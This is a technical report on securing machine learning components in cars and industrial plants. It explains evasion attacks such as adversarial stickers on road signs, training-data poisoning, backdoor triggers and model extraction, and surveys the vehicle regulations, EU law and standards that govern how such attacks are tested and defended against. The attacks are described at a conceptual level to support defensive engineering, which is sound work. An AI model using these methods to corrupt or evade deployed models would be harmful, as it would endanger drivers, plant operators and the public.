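# Building machine learning security testing and defences into automotive and industrial software development

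## Machine learning components, the attacks on them, and the development processes they enter

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a training procedure derives the rules for a task from examples, instead of engineers writing them. The result is a trained model, a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable values, called parameters. The procedure sets the parameters so that the function makes few errors on the examples. To train a model to recognise stop signs, for instance, engineers collect thousands of labelled photographs, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the labels often enough.

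Car makers and plant operators now put machine learning models into products and installations that can hurt people when they go wrong. An attacker can change a model's behaviour without touching the code, by altering its inputs or training data, and ordinary software tests do not check for this. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Most of its methods come from research laboratories, and the engineering problem is fitting them into development processes that both industries designed for a different kind of software.

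### Where the models sit

Dede, Naydenov and colleagues describe automated driving as a pipeline of perception, planning and control in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre. Developers break each stage into smaller tasks and usually train a separate model for each task. Perception takes in the most data from outside the car. Its models find lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and signs in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). By 2021, much of this technology was in use in cars that assist a driver rather than replace one.

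Cars also use models for tasks other than steering. A driver-monitoring model uses images from a cabin camera to detect whether the driver is drowsy or looking away. An intrusion detector monitors messages on the car's internal network and flags unusual ones. The detector is itself a security control, so an attacker who evades it removes a defence against the main attack.

In plants, models are part of operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government bodies, places them on the Purdue model, which arranges systems in layers from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies. Models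 at level 2 analyse supervisory data for early signs of faulty equipment, and those at level 3 predict maintenance needs from the historian, the database of past process readings. Factories also use models to inspect parts, typically from camera images. Large language models are mostly used in the business layers, and CISA advises that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant.

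### Two examples: a sign recogniser and a plant detector

A car maker buys a traffic-sign recogniser from a supplier as a camera unit with software inside. One model finds signs in each video frame, another assigns each sign to a class such as "speed limit 50", and a conventional program combines the results over several frames. The unit then sends the sign class and a confidence value over the vehicle network to the dashboard and the speed control. The supplier owns the training data and the model, and may have started from a third party's pre-trained model. The car maker owns the driving function and is responsible for it, but usually cannot look inside the unit. The unit has interfaces to the vehicle network and the software update channel. Its camera also takes input from the road, and no interface document controls that input, which anyone can alter with a sticker.

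The other example is an anomaly detector in a water-treatment plant. Sensors measure tank levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry, controllers operate the pumps and valves, and the historian stores the readings. The detector receives a copy of those readings, compares them with patterns it learned from normal operation, and computes an anomaly score. When the score passes a threshold, an operator gets an alarm. The detector does not control any pumps. The plant owner holds the data and is responsible for the water. A specialist company built the model, an equipment supplier delivered the controllers, and an integrator connected the systems and retrains the model when the plant changes. CISA asks owners to agree on responsibilities with all of these parties. It also favours designs that push data out of the control network over designs that give the outside system a standing connection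 into it.

The car maker ships the same model in every car of a series, so an attack that works on one car probably works on all of them. The detector is used only in this plant and was trained on the plant's normal operation, which makes it harder to copy and harder to test anywhere else.

### The attacks

The vocabulary now in general use comes from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals follow those of classical computer security. An attacker may want to make the system useless (an availability breakdown), make it give the answers the attacker wants (an integrity violation), or extract information from it (a privacy compromise). Privacy compromises include extracting the model itself.

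An evasion attack happens at deployment. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input, and an input that he has deliberately changed so that the model gives a wrong output is an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe the search for one as an optimisation problem, which a common textbook form puts like this:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

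Here $x$ is the original input, such as a camera image written as a long list of pixel values, and $y is the right answer for it. The model is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that is near zero when the model gives the right answer with confidence and large when it gives a wrong one. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, a list as long as $x$, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small over many examples, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $\delta$ to make the loss large on one example. The attack succeeds once the loss is high enough that the model's answer becomes wrong. To get a particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker instead minimises the loss computed with $t$ in place of $y$.

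A small $\delta$ can be enough because its effects add up across many pixel values. For example, a simple model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and sum the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the weights average 0.1 in size and the attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction that worsens the result, the score moves by about 3. Shifting only one value with an average weight would move it by 0.001. Real networks are more complex, but small changes to many inputs add up in them too.

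Most of the engineering work is in defining $\Delta$. Researchers often allow every pixel to change by at most a small $\epsilon$, which suits an attacker who can tamper with the image file. For a sticker, $\delta$ must be zero except on a patch of the sign, and the attack must still work as distance, viewing angle and light change. In the plant, the attacker can alter only the sensors he controls, and his readings must look physically possible. For example, they cannot show a tank filling faster than its inlet allows. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods taken directly from image research produce infeasible examples in such constrained settings. A test with the wrong $\Delta$ therefore provides little evidence about the product, whether the attack succeeds or fails. Even with the right $\Delta$, a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because attack programs are not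 guaranteed to find the best $\delta$.

Dede and colleagues show two such attacks on a traffic-sign recogniser. In one, a sticker-like pattern made it classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". In the other, a slight change across the whole image made it report more than 100 signs with high confidence, which is closer to jamming than to deception. For the plant detector, the right answer $y$ is "something is wrong", and the attacker wants readings that keep the anomaly score under the threshold while a pump does damage.

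The difficulty of an attack depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute directly which changes raise the loss. With black-box access, he can only observe the model's behaviour, or attack a substitute model and hope the attack also works on the target. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need only fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also buy the same car and experiment on it. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) cites a study of Android apps in which over 87% of those built on one Google toolkit were similar in structure, and an attack succeeded on all ten representative apps. Suppliers who start from the same public models may have the same problem.

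Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model before anyone uses it. Some degrade the model's overall performance, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal these. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs and is much harder to notice. Operators often retrain detectors like the plant's on recent data because the process drifts, so an attacker who gains access to the sensors before retraining can feed in readings that imitate a planned attack. The retrained detector then classifies the attack as normal.

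A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the classic version, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them, and the model learns to associate the patch with the false label. A sign recogniser with a backdoor could pass every accuracy test the car maker runs and still misread any sign that carries a certain yellow square. The attacker must interfere with training or the finished model, and later show the trigger on the road. Bought-in parts make the interference easier. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand poisoning through the supply chain "a critical open problem".

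Model extraction targets a model's confidentiality. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records its outputs, and uses them to build a copy that behaves similarly, though queries alone cannot produce an exact replica. The supplier loses intellectual property. The worse consequence for the car maker is that the attacker can practise evasion attacks on the copy with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of its internals.

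Few attacks have been documented in the wild, and they use cruder methods than formal optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that had marked 4,600 web pages as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by simply cropping, masking or blurring images. The known poisoning attacks targeted a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-sharing service, all of which kept learning from data that outsiders sent them. As of 2021, Dede and colleagues had found attacks on cars only in theoretical analysis and controlled experiments. A sensible test plan would include blurred and partly covered road signs as well as signs with optimised adversarial stickers.

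### Safety and security

Engineers in both industries distinguish safety from security, but many languages use the same word for both. CISA uses "safety" to mean functional safety in the physical world, where the system does not injure people or damage property. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems.

Mud on a sign is a safety problem that involves no attacker, while a stolen model is a security breach that doesn't immediately injure anyone. An attacker's sticker on the sign has a security cause and a safety effect. Most of the difficulty lies in such overlapping cases, because the two disciplines reason differently about likelihood. If the recogniser misreads one sign in 10,000 and the errors are random, a safety engineer can estimate how often one will occur at a dangerous junction. But an attacker chooses the junction, so she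 can infer almost nothing about that case from the error rate on ordinary images. This is why the formula above uses a maximum rather than an average.

In an industrial plant, an attack on a machine learning detector can work through the operators. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error or unnecessary shutdowns. An attacker who can trigger false alarms at will may not need to evade the detector, because repeated false alarms can wear operators down until they stop trusting it.

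### The V-model and the machine learning loop

Vehicle makers and many builders of industrial equipment follow the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, turning the needs of the whole product into system requirements, a system design, requirements for each component, and finally detailed software design and code. They test up the right arm in reverse order, from single units of code to the integrated component, the system and the whole vehicle. Each level of testing checks the matching level on the left, so unit tests check the detailed design and vehicle tests check the vehicle requirements. Engineers also link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, so that an assessor can trace any requirement through both.

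Machine learning teams work in a loop that runs from data through training, evaluation and deployment, then back to data. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2023), in *MLSMM*, use a workflow of nine stages: the team sets requirements for the model; collects, cleans and labels data; chooses the features the model will use; trains and evaluates the model; then deploys and monitors it. For the sign recogniser, monitoring might reveal poor results on snow-covered signs, and the team would gather pictures of snowy signs and train again. Evaluation uses a test set of labelled examples kept out of training, and its main result is a percentage.

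The loop can replace coding at the bottom of the V, and many companies in effect put it there. It fits badly in three respects.

A machine learning component has no line-by-line specification. "Recognise speed-limit signs up to 60 metres away" is a good component requirement, but nobody can refine it into rules about pixels, which is why the company needs machine learning. Dede and colleagues describe "implicit rules" based on the statistics of large data collections. The training data serves as part of the specification, so poisoning it amounts to an unauthorised change to the requirements, which is one reason poisoning is so awkward. Code coverage, a standard measure of how thorough unit tests are, also loses most of its meaning. A typical image network executes the same operations on every picture, so a single test image covers nearly all of the code.

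A model's behaviour also depends on data that keeps changing. CISA lists model drift among the main risks in plants. When the process changes, for example because a pump was replaced, the readings can stop resembling the training data, and the model gets worse without being modified. Dede and colleagues conclude that security and robustness checks have to continue through the whole lifecycle, whereas the V-model nominally ends when the vehicle passes its last test.

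Retraining can change every parameter in a model, so developers can't list the affected functions and rerun only their tests, as they can after fixing a bug in ordinary software. The new version may score better on average and yet misread a sign that the old one got right, or fail under an attack that the old one withstood, so earlier attack results can't be assumed to hold for it.

The upper levels of the V-model still apply almost unchanged, because engineers can design for and test a requirement such as "the car must not accelerate because of one misread sign" whatever is inside the camera unit. The problem is at the bottom level, where engineers usually replace the detailed specification with measured properties on stated data sets. This works tolerably for accuracy, but it works for security only if someone has also written down $\Delta$, the attacker's access and the effort to assume,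 which development teams do not usually do.

### What practitioners do

The best-known evidence on this is now dated. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which does not match its findings.) Only five had a working knowledge of the subject and six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, busy with phishing and malware, said it "looks futuristic".

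Two of the observations apply directly to bought-in components. Many security analysts wrongly assumed that well-known libraries such as TensorFlow were already hardened against these attacks. Organisations also tended to pass responsibility to their suppliers, and one respondent expected the cloud provider to deliver robust algorithms. A car maker could easily expect the same of its camera supplier.

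Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked the organisations they interviewed which single attack would hurt them most. Poisoning got 10 votes, model theft six, adversarial examples two, and adversarial examples in the physical world none. The last result offers carmakers little reassurance, because the researchers suggest that these organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. Ten were cybersecurity firms, five were in healthcare, and the closest to a manufacturer was one food processor.

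*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals online and separately observed 15 students attempting two security puzzles. It recruited the professionals partly at a conference in 2023. Five of the 12 had met a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. Eight had worked with neural networks, and when asked which attack on one was most plausible, five chose poisoning, two altered inputs and one reverse engineering. Poisoning ranks first here too, which seems about right for a plant that retrains on its own data. The order may well be reversed for the sign recogniser, because a sticker costs almost nothing and the supplier holds the training data.

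The data reported by Kakkad and colleagues do not support their main finding, that a background in security goes with greater concern about these attacks. They report values of 0.017 for experience in security, 0.035 for education in security and 0.001 for education in privacy, and treat anything under 0.05 as a real association. But their formula gives only the probability of the observed table of answers, whereas Fisher's exact test, which they name, adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as unlikely. Applied to their printed tables, the test gives p-values of about 0.80, 0.07 and 0.73. The survey question, as printed, is also partly about whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", not about attacks. A survey of 12 people was unlikely to settle the matter.

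The 15 students attempted two capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player manipulates a system until it reveals a hidden string. Nine had learned about web attacks from such contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. In the easier challenge, they had to feed sentences to a text classifier until its confidence passed 80% in every category, and 12 succeeded. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery chatbot so that it would mistake one kind of cookie for something else. None succeeded in the 15 minutes allowed, though nearly half said the time was too short.

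## What laws and standards require, and at which stage

UN vehicle rules require a car maker to assess and treat every relevant cyber risk, including a sticker that makes a model misread a speed limit. The maker therefore has a duty to test its models against adversarial examples, although no law in force today expressly requires it. European Union law may go further for the water-treatment detector. Article 15(5) of the AI Act names evasion and poisoning, and it could apply to the detector from 2 December 2027, depending largely on the purpose its supplier declares.

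Laws bind companies directly, but standards are voluntary unless a customer writes one into a contract. If the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Most of the standards below apply to a development team because a contract requires them.

### Type approval for cars

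In the EU, Japan and the other countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each vehicle type before selling it. The United States does not use this system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets cybersecurity rules for vehicles in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), usually called R155. In the EU, the rules have covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cyber security management system, which covers how it finds, treats, tests and monitors risks until the last vehicle of a type is no longer in use. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then document an "exhaustive risk assessment", the protective measures, and tests showing that the measures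 work.

The main text of R155 does not mention machine learning. Annex 5 lists threats that every assessment must consider, most of which concern servers, messages, updates and code. The entry closest to an attack on a machine learning model covers falsifying what a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. An assessor could read that entry broadly enough to include a sticker on a road sign that fools a car's sign recogniser, but doesn't need to, because the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". Attacks on sign recognisers have been published for years, so a car maker would find it hard to argue that this risk is irrelevant.

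Enforcement is weaker than the wording suggests, because the authority tests only a sample of the measures on a vehicle and concentrates on risks that the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer rates the sticker attack low or overlooks it, the authority will probably not test it.

R155 helps a car maker whose supplier will not give it access to the camera unit's internals. The car maker has to show that it manages supplier-related risks. If the supplier invokes trade secrets, either the supplier or the car maker must still give the authority enough information for its checks, in confidence. The authority has to refuse approval if it gets too little information. This gives the car maker a good argument for demanding attack test results from the supplier, though it doesn't entitle the car maker to the model's parameters.

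After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its measures still work. It must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a second certified management system, for software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether it changes anything the authority approved, and it must protect the update against tampering. A retrained traffic-sign recognition model counts as an update even if the code is unchanged.

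The newest UN regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. A UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter wait of roughly one month, while CLEPA, the suppliers' association, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

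R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring on the road. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The sign recogniser comes under R185 only if it is part of such a driving system, but R155 applies to it either way.

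Authorities have little guidance on judging machine learning evidence. They "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to the proposal for a UN working group on the subject (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* entry). Under its revised terms, the group is to produce a reference document of guiding questions and answers, with initial outputs due in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* entry). Until authorities share such a document, two of them may well judge the same attack tests differently.

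### The engineering standards behind the approval

R155 does not prescribe an engineering method. A footnote lists ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the predecessor of ISO 21448 as examples of standards an authority's staff should know, and car makers use these standards to produce their evidence.

ISO/SAE 21434:2021, the automotive cybersecurity standard, covers a vehicle from concept through development, validation, production and operation to the end of support. At the concept stage, the team carries out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) and derives security goals from it. Under another clause, customer and supplier agree in writing who does which security work. For testing, the standard recommends methods such as fuzzing (feeding a program malformed inputs) and penetration testing, in which testers attack the product as an outsider would. These methods find flaws in the camera unit's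 code and interfaces, but they will not find its vulnerability to adversarial stickers unless the team has listed the road scene as a route of attack in the TARA.

The safety standards cover the remaining causes of a misread sign. ISO 26262:2018 covers faults, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. ISO 21448:2022 covers functions that have no fault but still aren't good enough, such as a model that misreads a muddy sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a sticker designed to fool the model falls under ISO/SAE 21434, although the people who know most about misread signs usually work under ISO 21448. A company should therefore make its safety and security teams share their lists of what can go wrong with a sign.

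ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the only one of the ISO documents here written for AI in cars, and it concentrates on machine learning. It describes properties of a model that a manufacturer can use in a safety argument. Its scope covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but does not mention attackers. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

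Automotive SPICE is a scheme for assessing how well a supplier develops software, and car makers commonly write it into contracts. Version 4.0, from 2023, added four machine learning processes: requirements analysis (MLE.1), architecture (MLE.2), training (MLE.3) and model testing (MLE.4). A fifth new process, SUP.11, covers training data management. MLE.4 requires tests of both the trained model and the deployed one, which may differ because engineers often compress a model to fit the chip. Results from attacking the trained model may not hold for the compressed version, so MLE.4 is a natural place to add attack tests, although none of the five processes requires them. A car maker that wants them has to include robustness under attack in the model's requirements, which are then tested under MLE.4.

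R155, R156, ISO/SAE 21434 and Automotive SPICE all cover attacks on machine learning models only implicitly, so a supplier can pass an assessment under any of them without testing its model against an attack.

### How the AI Act reaches cars and machines

Most of the AI Act's product requirements apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 15(5), these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers (the companies that sell a system under their own name) need measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks such as model extraction, and model flaws.

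Annex I of the Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. Article 15(5) directly binds manufacturers whose products fall under the laws in Section A. For products under the laws in Section B, its requirements apply only through the sector's own rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the lists with effect from 27 July 2026. Law firms' summaries of the change disagree in places, so the text in the Official Journal is the one to rely on.

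The motor vehicle laws have always been in Section B. For products in that section, only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply in full. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, apply once the high-risk requirements have been written into the sector's rules. Article 15 is not among these, so a car maker has no direct duty under Article 15(5), now or later. When the Commission writes new rules under the vehicle approval laws, it must take the high-risk requirements into account. According to a recital, this is expected "in due course", and the omnibus sets no deadline.

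Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, so Article 15(5) will not bind machine builders directly either. But the omnibus does set a deadline for machinery. The Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, builders can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show compliance.

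The Commission must add these machinery requirements, although the law firm Lewis Silkin writes that it "may". The firm also counts autonomous vehicles among the machinery concerned. That is right for a driverless forklift, but road cars have their own approval laws. The Official Journal gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for acts that remove overlaps between the AI Act and other product laws, not 2 August 2028 as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states. These acts concern Section A only, so they affect neither cars nor machinery.

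### Plants and industrial products

The AI Act covers the water-treatment detector by another route, Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, including AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

The answer then depends on whether the detector is a "safety component". The omnibus defines one as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. A detector sold to warn of dangerous chemical dosing meets the first half of this definition. One sold to spot worn pumps probably meets neither half, provided that independent safety systems keep the water safe when the detector misses something. If operators come to rely on its alarms for safety, it may meet the second half.

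A supplier might prefer to call the detector a security tool, since a recital of the original Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. But the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, puts intrusion detection systems in a class that needs an outside assessment. The supplier should settle the intended purpose in writing before development starts, because changing it later can change the whole set of obligations.

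Detectors on the market before 2 December 2027 can stay as they are until their design changes significantly. A recital of the omnibus extends this to further units of the same type and model. The original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which is roughly one that the supplier did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Routine retraining on the same kind of data probably doesn't count as a significant change, but a new network design probably does. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

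The omnibus also strengthened the position of companies that buy models from suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A breach can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A detector company that starts from a free specialised model must therefore do its own checks.

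The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected equipment sold in the EU, but not cars and their parts, which come under vehicle law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess cybersecurity risks, design products securely, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The Act's binding text covers attacks on models only implicitly, though a recital on high-risk AI mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

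A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act. The rule applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A declaration based on encrypted connections and timely patches, with no evidence about the model, would not cover poisoning or evasion.

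The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers, for example, a robot that slows down when its camera detects a person. A machine's control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. The regulation doesn't list attacks on models, but an adversarial pattern on a worker's jacket would count as such an attempt. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an outside assessment. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The water-treatment detector doesn't control a machine, so it probably falls outside this law.

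IEC 62443-4-1 is the usual standard for developing industrial control products securely. Its eight practices are managing security, specifying requirements, designing securely, implementing securely, testing, handling reported flaws, delivering updates and writing user guidelines. The requirements practice includes a threat model, and the testing practice requires tests of each protective measure as well as vulnerability and penetration tests. The 2018 text does not mention machine learning, but its structure is still useful because a team that adds poisoning and evasion to the threat model must then test its protection against them.

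The standard is written for the product's developer. For plant owners, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance in December 2025. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether to use it in the plant at all, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and fail-safes. The risks it covers include manipulated data and models. Owners will benefit most from using the guidance before they buy, when they can still write conditions into the contract.

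### Documents that list attacks on models

For developers of high-risk systems, the most important of these is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that is meant to support Article 15(5). They sent it to their members for comment in May 2026, and the Slovenian standards institute listed it as a draft for comment in July. It can still change, and following it gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites a final version in the Official Journal.

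The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of threat in Article 15(5). Clause 11, on testing, covers life cycle triggers (the events that call for a test), resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, red-team exercises and acceptance criteria. The part on adversarial testing has separate headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker knows. The last of these matches the distinction between white-box and black-box access. Clause 11 takes up about four of the draft's 55 pages, so a team should expect to set its own numerical thresholds, but it can use the headings as an outline for a test plan.

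The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical one. This excludes large, visible stickers and sets of sensor readings that an attacker has replaced entirely, although both fit the draft's broader term, model evasion. A supplier could meet the narrow definition by testing only for faint pixel noise, leaving out the attacks that are easiest to carry out on a road.

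CEN and CENELEC also make an exception for immature techniques. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible because few defences withstand a determined attacker, but it relies heavily on the written justification.

ETSI EN 304 223, already published by Europe's telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI under 13 principles, grouped into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It mentions data poisoning among the threats and requires security testing before release. It applies to deep neural networks, so a plant detector built on simpler statistics is outside its scope. ISO/IEC 27090:2026 gives guidance on threats specific to AI systems and on ways to detect and reduce them. It contains no requirements, so a supplier cannot prove conformity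 with it but can use it as a checklist for the threat analysis.

A car maker could reasonably write clause 11 of prEN 18282 into the supplier contract for the sign recogniser. The draft's introduction allows use outside the high-risk category. Future EU vehicle rules must take Article 15 into account, and a camera unit chosen today may still be in production when those rules take effect.

### Obligations by stage

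The table covers both industries. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding, and the AI Act entries apply only to high-risk systems.

| Stage | Document | Required activity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | UNECE R155 and R156 (cars) | Set up management systems for security and software updates | Certificates, renewed at least every three years |
| Before the project | IEC 62443-4-1 (industry) | Define the secure development process and who is responsible | Process descriptions, training records |
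| Product definition | AI Act Article 6, as amended by the European Union in 2026 | Decide whether the model is a safety component | Written intended purpose and classification |
| Supplier contract | ISO/SAE 21434 (cars); AI Act Article 25(4), from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Agree on security work, information and technical access | Signed agreement with the supplier |
| Concept | UNECE R155, ISO/SAE 21434 (cars) | Assess threats, including those to the model | TARA, security goals |
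| Concept | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 (cars) | Analyse hazards from faults and from insufficient performance | Hazard analysis, safety requirements |
| Concept | IEC 62443-4-1; Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027 (industry) | Model threats and assess cybersecurity risks | Threat model, risk assessment |
| Model requirements and data | Automotive SPICE MLE.1 and SUP.11, ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Specify model and data requirements, and manage data quality | Model requirements, data records |
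| Model design and training | Automotive SPICE MLE.2 and MLE.3 (cars); ETSI EN 304 223 | Design and train the model, and protect and document its data | Training records, inventory of models and data |
| Model testing | Automotive SPICE MLE.4 (cars); prEN 18282 clause 11, a draft by CEN and CENELEC | Test the trained and deployed model, and under the draft also attack it | Test specification, attacker assumptions, results against acceptance criteria |
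| System testing | UNECE R155, ISO/SAE 21434 (cars); IEC 62443-4-1 (industry) | Show that protective measures work in the whole product | Verification, validation and penetration test reports |
| Approval or sale | UNECE R155; R185, from the end of January 2027 at the earliest (cars) | Submit the vehicle type, and for automated driving also the safety case | Type approval |
| Approval or sale | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027; AI Act Article 15(5), from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027 | Assess conformity with each law that applies | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity |
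| Operation | UNECE R155 (cars) | Monitor for attacks and check that measures still work | Report to the authority at least once a year |
| Operation | Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026; CISA guidance (industry) | Report exploited vulnerabilities, and keep operators in charge | Incident reports, operating procedures |
| Retraining and updates | UNECE R155 and R156 (cars); prEN 18282 clause 11 (draft) | Assess the effect on the approval, and repeat tests when a trigger occurs | Update record, notice to the authority, new test results |
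| End of support | ISO/SAE 21434 (cars); ETSI EN 304 223 | Announce the end of support, and dispose of data and models securely | Notice to customers, disposal record |

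## From threat analysis to a requirement that can be tested

A vehicle project team uses its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to decide which attacks it will spend money defending against. ISO/SAE 21434 lists the activities of a TARA but doesn't prescribe how to carry them out, so the team must decide how to account for a trained model, its data and the road in front of the camera.

### Assets, damage and attack paths

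The team first defines the item, which is the system under analysis, with its boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and operational environment. Here it is the camera unit plus the speed control that acts on its messages, and the environment includes road signs that strangers can touch. *Securing Smart Vehicles* (Mohamed, Aslan and Arafa, 2025) followed four projects at one company. In one of them, practitioners had not described the operational environment, which ISO/SAE 21434 requires. They had worked from Automotive SPICE for Cybersecurity, an extension of the supplier assessment scheme, and the extension does not mention an item definition. A team that leaves out the environment in this way will probably overlook the sticker at this point.

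The next step is to list the assets, meaning anything whose compromise could lead to damage. Security teams are used to listing keys, firmware and network messages, but for a model they should add its parameters (also called weights), the training images and labels, any pre-trained model it started from, and the scene that reaches the lens. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) provides questions that help to find such assets. They cover whether the data came from trustworthy sources, who had access to them, how the company stored the trained model, and whether anything checks the authenticity of the model's input, which nothing does for a camera looking at a road.

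In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) carry out a joint safety and security analysis for camera perception. They start from six assets but set aside three, including the training and update pipeline, because the weaknesses of neural networks do not directly affect those three. They still rate the risk of poisoned training data, but as a threat to the model's behaviour. For a bought-in model, it seems wiser to keep the pipeline on the list, since the supplier would have to stop the poisoning there.

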